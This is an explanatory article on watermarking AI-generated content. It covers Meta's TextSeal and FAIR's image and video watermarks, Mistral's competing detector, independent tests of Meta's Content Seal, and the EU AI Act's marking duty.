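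Further experiments suggest that the evidence can be fragile. In a test of closed models trained entirely on watermarked text, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a window of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. P-values were far higher when the training text was in English and the test was in another language. Training a small add-on instead of all the weights also weakened the trace. In a model whose original training text was 10% watermarked, a second round of fine-tuning on human text raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence.

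A low p-value shows that the training data included the owner's text, but not how it got there. A developer may have bought answers from contractors who secretly used a chatbot, or collected them from the web.

Fernandez's method for tracing leaked models marks the weights of large transformers, the networks behind language models, without any training. It changes the weights in ways that leave the model's output the same, called functional invariants, such as reordering the units inside a layer. Each recipient can get a copy that behaves identically but has its own arrangement of weights.

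### TextSeal

Fernandez and Sander continued this work at Meta without Inria. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, May 2026) describes a watermark based on Gumbel-max and intended for commercial chatbots.

With a fixed key, plain Gumbel-max always produces the same answer to the same prompt, and the model can get stuck in a loop when a window of tokens recurs. TextSeal instead uses two keys and picks one at random for each token, by default the main key 90% of the time and the other 10%. The key used for each token is unknown at detection, so the detector computes the score under both keys and adds the two scores with weights 0.9 and 0.1. A more even split makes answers more varied but weakens the watermark signal.

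The two keys also suit speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one accepts or replaces them. TextSeal uses one key for the drafts and the other for the replacements. In tests, the large model accepted as many drafted tokens as it did without a watermark, and TextSeal increased the time per token by at most 0.3%.

TextSeal's detector also gives more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible options. It estimates the entropy at each position with a second, usually smaller, language model and weights the token's score between 0.1 and 1 accordingly. *Three Bricks* had similarly weighted tokens by the generator's own probabilities, but edits to the text eliminated the gain. On unedited answers, TextSeal's weighting with a small compressed model lowered the median p-value from about 1 in 63,000 to 1 in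 1.6 million. Using the 27-billion-parameter generator itself lowered it to about 1 in 160 million but took 50 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.4. The weighted score no longer follows an exact gamma distribution, so the researchers use an approximation. On a million Wikipedia passages, the observed false positive rate never exceeded the computed one.

The third addition finds watermarked passages inside longer documents. The detector scores overlapping windows of text in a range of sizes, each double the last, and corrects the p-value for the number of windows, which is about 960 for a document of 12,000 tokens. Sander and colleagues hid 400 watermarked tokens in Wikipedia texts of increasing length. With a p-value threshold of 0.01, a test of the whole document stopped detecting the watermark beyond about 4,000 tokens, while the window search still gave a p-value below 1 in 10,000 at 12,000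 tokens. The search failed when they split the 400 tokens into five pieces, because 80 tokens are too few to give a significant p-value after the correction.

The watermark had little effect on quality. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, human raters preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the ordinary one 620 times, and the rest were ties. Average accuracy over 12 benchmarks was 70.6% both with and without the watermark at the lower of two randomness settings. Programming was an exception, averaging 71.2% with the watermark and 73.6% without, although the researchers describe the drop as one to two points. They trace failures on one of the two programming tests to missing import lines rather than bad reasoning, and found that changing the key or the random seed caused differences of similar size.

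Detection is less certain for short answers. On the multilingual questions, where answers averaged 150 tokens, TextSeal detected 63% of watermarked responses at a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

Meta also presents TextSeal as protection against distillation, the training of a smaller "student" model on a larger one's output. The researchers fine-tuned a student with 3 billion parameters on 2,352 watermarked solutions to mathematics problems, then fed the solutions back to it in reading mode. The test for the watermark gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁸⁴, or 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ with the best of several entropy weightings. But all the training text was watermarked, and the researchers had both the student's weights and the exact text, which is the easiest of the four cases in the 2024 paper. A company that suspects a competitor of distillation may have neither. TextSeal can help prove distillation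 afterwards but can't prevent it. Training on the watermarked solutions still raised the student's accuracy on school mathematics from 64.5% to 79.9%.

### TextOrca and vLLM

On 2 December 2026, soon after TextSeal, the French AI company Mistral published a competing watermark, Keyrings, and a detector, TextOrca, both described in Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*. Like TextSeal, Keyrings uses Gumbel-max sampling, but it has several hidden sets of keys and picks one set for each request. TextOrca groups tokens by probability and, like TextSeal's detector, gives some more weight than others. It calculates its p-value with a closed formula that never understates the chance of a false positive. Mistral has machine-checked proofs of the method's guarantees, whereas TextSeal's weighted p-value is an approximation supported by experiments.

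TextOrca can also read TextSeal's watermark, and on the same TextSeal outputs, Mistral detected more watermarked responses with TextOrca than with TextSeal's official detector. In a comparison of complete systems on 256-token responses, with a similar loss of variety, Keyrings with TextOrca detected 91–95% at a target false positive rate of one in a thousand, more than TextSeal or Google's SynthID-Text. These percentages aren't comparable with TextSeal's 63%, which comes from shorter answers by a different model.

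Mistral clearly used Meta's work as a benchmark, but that doesn't mean Keyrings derives from TextSeal, since Gumbel-max sampling is Aaronson's idea. On the same day, Mistral introduced marking and detection in its own products. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, marking is on by default in its assistant, Vibe, and optional for developers.

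The link to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, is less clear. *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) describes a Gumbel-max watermark that uses a window of four tokens by default. Rialland works at Mistral, and the other two work at the software company Red Hat. They tested a "dual-key" version on three benchmarks and found differences of at most two points, within the margin of error. The name is similar to that of TextSeal's two-key method, which Meta had published four months earlier, but this alone doesn't establish that vLLM's developers took the idea from Meta.

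Gumbel-max has also spread independently of Rennes and FAIR. Aaronson writes that Anthropic now watermarks the output of its model Claude with a scheme based on Google's SynthID, which derives from the 2022 Gumbel-max proposal.

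## From the thesis to Meta's tools and products, 2023–2026

According to his CV, Fernandez was working on watermarks for three Meta products while he was still a student: the image generator Imagine, which he credits with 100,000 daily users; the speech translator Seamless; and Audiobox, a speech generator that he connects with automatic dubbing on Instagram. For the years after his doctorate, he adds Facebook videos, the Instagram feed and the video generator MovieGen.

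Meta has confirmed that Imagine's pictures carry a watermark but has not confirmed which method it uses. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, described a combination of visible markers, invisible watermarks and metadata, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. The metadata includes a standard field that labels the picture as AI-generated. Other platforms can read this field easily, but it can disappear when someone edits or re-encodes the file. The watermark is meant to keep the picture identifiable when that happens.

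The watermark in Imagine was probably not Stable Signature, at least at first. Imagine already used an invisible watermark in early 2024, when Meta, according to The Decoder, described Stable Signature as a technology it was still exploring.

On Instagram, the purpose was instead to automate copy detection, which Fernandez says saves $1.4 million a year. He had designed the self-supervised watermark and active indexing for the same task in 2022, but he doesn't say in his CV which method Instagram uses.

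### Watermark Anything, Video Seal and Pixel Seal

From late 2024, FAIR released a series of post-hoc watermarks for images and video, with code that anyone can use. The first addressed the problem of partly watermarked images, as AudioSeal had done for speech. If someone pastes a piece of a watermarked picture into an ordinary photograph, an extractor that reads one message from the whole image can miss the watermark.

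*Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes an extractor that divides an image into watermarked and unmarked areas, then reads the messages in the watermarked ones. It can therefore find several different messages in one collage. The researchers first trained the embedder and extractor together without limiting how visible the watermark was, then trained both further to hide the watermark and handle several messages.

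The extractor read separate 32-bit messages, with less than one bit of error, from areas no larger than a tenth of the image. A tenth of a 256-by-256-pixel image is a patch of about 81 by 81 pixels. If the bits read from unmarked images behaved like coin tosses, a patch would match at least 31 bits of a given message about once in 130 million tries.

Video Seal followed in December 2024. It adapts a network designed for single images, whereas many earlier video watermarks used networks that process a block of frames together, which takes a lot of computation. The Decoder reported that Meta released the model and its training code under the permissive MIT licence, along with a demonstration and Omni Seal Bench, which ranks watermarks for different media.

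Tests in *Video Seal* (2024) show how much a watermark's robustness depends on the type of edit. In one comparison, all six watermarks kept a bit accuracy of at least 91% after fairly heavy JPEG compression. After a strong hue shift, four fell to 50% or lower, which is no better than guessing, while the other two stayed at 95% or above.

Video Seal's first version also left small but clearly visible blobs in flat areas such as the sky. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to the usual way of training an embedder, which penalizes visible changes with a formula such as the average squared difference between pixels. Such a formula treats a change in a clear sky like a change in grass, although people notice the change in the sky much more easily.

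Pixel Seal drops these formulas and relies on a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell watermarked images from originals. The embedder learns to fool it. To make the discriminator stricter, the training program shows it an exaggerated version of the watermark,

x̂_w = x + β(x_w − x),

where x is the original image and x_w the watermarked one. With β above 1, faint artifacts become easier to spot, and the embedder has to remove them. With β below 1, the watermark is more visible and more robust.

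Training for invisibility and robustness at once often fails because adding no watermark gives the best invisibility, while the most robust watermark is clearly visible. Souček and colleagues therefore start with a strong, visible watermark and train only for reading the message. Once bit accuracy stops improving, they add the discriminator and gradually reduce the watermark's strength.

The embedder works on a 256 by 256 pixel copy of the picture, and enlarging its pattern to the full size of a photograph also produced visible artifacts. Pixel Seal simulates this enlargement during training. It also multiplies the enlarged pattern by a map of how much change each pixel of the original can hide, so the watermark is stronger along edges and weaker in smooth areas.

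In 2026, Fernandez showed an example with a 256-bit message and a PSNR of about 48 decibels. At that PSNR, each pixel typically changes by one brightness level out of 255, compared with about eight levels at Stable Signature's 30 decibels. The longer message also tolerates more damage. By the binomial formula, a false positive rate of one in a million requires 41 matching bits (85%) in a 48-bit message, but only about 167 (65%) in a 256-bit message.

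Souček and colleagues present this formula as an advantage because it gives a false positive rate without calibration on unmarked images. But they note that it assumes unmarked images yield every message with equal probability. That is not true of HiDDeN's extractor, so a platform would be wise to test the formula on unmarked images before relying on it.

### Inria's part in the later tools

The author lists show that the formal collaboration ended around the time Fernandez defended his thesis in January 2025. Furon co-authored Stable Signature, AudioSeal, the radioactivity paper and Watermark Anything, all published or posted before the defense. Pixel Seal has eight authors, all of whom worked at FAIR, and neither DistSeal nor TextSeal has an Inria author.

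The joint work still shaped the later tools. Pixel Seal takes two elements from Watermark Anything, which Furon and Douze co-wrote. One is the map of how much change each pixel can hide, and the other is the practice of starting with a strong, visible watermark. Souček and colleagues credit the earlier paper for both. This credit is firmer evidence of influence than a shared name or author, although Pixel Seal is a research model rather than a product.

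Meta Seal, a collection that Meta offers under the MIT licence, includes work from both periods. It contains the tools for finished content, the radioactivity method for training data, and Stable Signature and DistSeal for image generators. Among its tools for related problems, Sync Seal helps undo rotations and other geometric changes to an image, WMAR watermarks pictures from autoregressive generators as they are made, and another method marks the questions in a benchmark so that its owner can tell whether a model trained on them. WMForger is an attack tool that forges watermarks without access to the system that made them, so that researchers can look for weaknesses.

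### Watermarking video on Meta's servers

In November 2025, Meta described on its engineering blog how it uses invisible video watermarks at large scale. The watermarks help the company detect AI-generated videos, find out who posted a video first and identify the tool that made it, such as Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses.

The engineers built the watermark as a filter for FFmpeg, a standard program for processing video. They expected to run it on GPUs because the embedder is a neural network. But the GPUs available to them had no video encoders, so they had to send each frame to the GPU for watermarking and back to the CPU for compression. Loading the model also took much of the total time, and running several jobs on one machine slowed each of them.

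Running everything on CPUs at first took more than twice as long as the GPU version. After the engineers tuned how the program divided work among processor threads and how it sampled frames, the total time for a single job came within 5% of the GPU version. CPUs could also run several jobs at once without slowing down, which made them cheaper overall.

Compression was a harder problem because a watermark adds detail that a video encoder can't predict and so can't leave out to save space. The first version raised the bitrate needed for the same picture quality, and so the bandwidth viewers would use, by around 20%. The engineers "largely reduced" this increase by watermarking only selected frames, but they gave no final figure.

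They also found visible artifacts in videos that scored well on the standard quality measures, and eventually asked crowds of people to inspect the results. Souček and colleagues found the same weakness in training and dropped such measures.

The engineering account mentions Video Seal as an example of the state of the art but does not say which model Meta runs. *Pixel Seal*, by Souček and colleagues at Meta, cites the account and notes that details of the methods Google and Meta use are scarce. Fernandez's CV is therefore the most direct evidence that FAIR's watermarks are in Facebook videos.

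### Why companies watermark finished content

The thesis gave prominence to watermarks added during generation, but companies mostly use post-hoc watermarking, which marks content after it is generated. In *What We Need From Watermarking Research to Scale Image Provenance*, Fernandez (2026) told a workshop at the CVPR computer vision conference in June that companies use post-hoc watermarking "almost all the time", except for text.

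He explained why with the example of Tree-Ring, a 2023 method that hides a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Detecting the pattern requires running the generation process backwards from the finished image, which takes about ten seconds. One machine would need more than 300 years to check a billion images this way, so Facebook and Instagram could not use it on every image their users upload.

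Detection also depends on the generator. When the company replaces its model, it has to check each image against both the old version and the new one, which doubles the computation. A post-hoc watermark can stay the same whichever model made the picture. It also works on photographs. Meta sells camera glasses and wants to mark their pictures as genuine, so it would have to develop a post-hoc method anyway.

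The last obstacle is organisational. Teams that build image generators do not like other teams changing their sampling, and a final round of fine-tuning for the watermark complicates every release.

Some of these objections are weaker against Stable Signature, whose extractor needs only one quick pass and could serve several generators. But Stable Signature still requires changes to each generator, and its protection against people who download the model is of little use to a company that runs the model on its own servers.

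Fernandez acknowledged that post-hoc watermarks are easier to remove deliberately than watermarks added during generation, which can change the content of a picture rather than just its fine detail. Attackers can often erase a post-hoc watermark by passing the image through another generative model, which reconstructs the picture without the faint pattern.

### Content Seal

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, with an invisible watermark called Content Seal. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), the watermark stays intact when people crop, compress, resize or screenshot a picture. Meta also opened a preview of a website where anyone can check an image for the watermark.

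Content Seal's relation to FAIR's open tools is uncertain. According to Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*, Meta said that the version in Muse Image is proprietary but that it had earlier released open-source versions of the technology. Neither the article nor Meta's announcement names any of those versions. Pixel Seal is a plausible guess, since it was FAIR's newest image watermark and the researchers had tested it on 1,000 pictures from Meta AI.

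In Engadget's trial, the detector recognised new images, edited ones and screenshots, but not pictures from Meta's older models. It also stopped working after a handful of checks because of a daily limit. The limit puzzled Engadget, but it may be a security measure, because someone who can query a detector without restriction can keep altering an image until the watermark disappears.

Three days after the launch, Reuters published a less favourable test, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (Vyas and Davis, 2026). The journalists made 40 pictures with Muse Image. The detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after the journalists cropped them to about a third to a half of their size.

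Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. But these crops were mild by the standards of the research, in which Stable Signature's watermark was detected in more than 90% of pictures cropped to a tenth of the original. The comparison is loose, because Meta has not published its detector's false positive rate, and a stricter threshold misses more images. The sample of forty pictures is also small, so the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Even 40% is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that the signal stays intact.

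In its guidance, Meta told users that a negative result makes it "unlikely" that the image came from its AI. The detector's misses weaken that inference. Suppose there is an even chance that a cropped picture came from Muse Image. If the detector misses 55% of cropped Muse Image pictures and never flags pictures from other sources, a negative result lowers that chance only to about 35%.

The Verge's *Meta made its own AI detection system* argued that Meta should have used Google's SynthID instead, and said Content Seal seemed less accessible and less reliable. It also noted that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, had called on Meta in March to use its own tools against deceptive AI content.

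There was still little independent evidence after that. At the end of the summer, EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, wrote that journalists and researchers had tested Meta's detector less than Google's or OpenAI's, and it cited only the Reuters result. By then, Meta's detector also accepted video and audio.

### Trust, interoperability and the EU's marking duty

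In their 2024 position paper *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking*, Fernandez, Level and Furon call robustness "not truly problematic". They consider it more urgent to settle how people should use and trust detection results, and how different companies' systems can work together.

The Reuters test counts against the first part of this argument, at least for the product Meta shipped. Robustness also affects trust, because nobody can rely on a negative result if ordinary cropping removes the watermark.

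Later events have supported the paper on trust and interoperability. A positive result from Meta's detector means that someone generated *or edited* the picture with Meta AI, so a retouched photograph and a fully generated image can get the same result. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, found a similar problem with an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump and the politician Ken Paxton beside Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Google's chatbot Gemini replied that Grimace had been added to a real photograph of the two men, but Google's tools had generated the whole image.

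Interoperability has advanced mostly without Meta. OpenAI has adopted SynthID, and on 7 October 2026 Google opened a public website. Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that the site covers content from Google and its industry partners, which Novak lists as OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Content Seal is not compatible with SynthID or with C2PA, a shared standard for metadata about a file's origin. Someone with a picture of unknown origin therefore has to check Meta's detector separately.

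According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format. The duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to EBU Spotlight. The Act also calls for the marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable.

A code of practice from June 2026 sets out how companies can comply. According to IPTC, the code's signatories agree to present detection results clearly and to include any other information in the watermark or metadata. IPTC also expects the code to let outside organisations build automated checks, so that fact-checkers no longer have to upload a picture to each company's site by hand. Fernandez lists himself as a technical advisor on the code but does not say what he contributed.

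OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 that it was expanding its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the Act, and Mistral cited the same law for its own marking.
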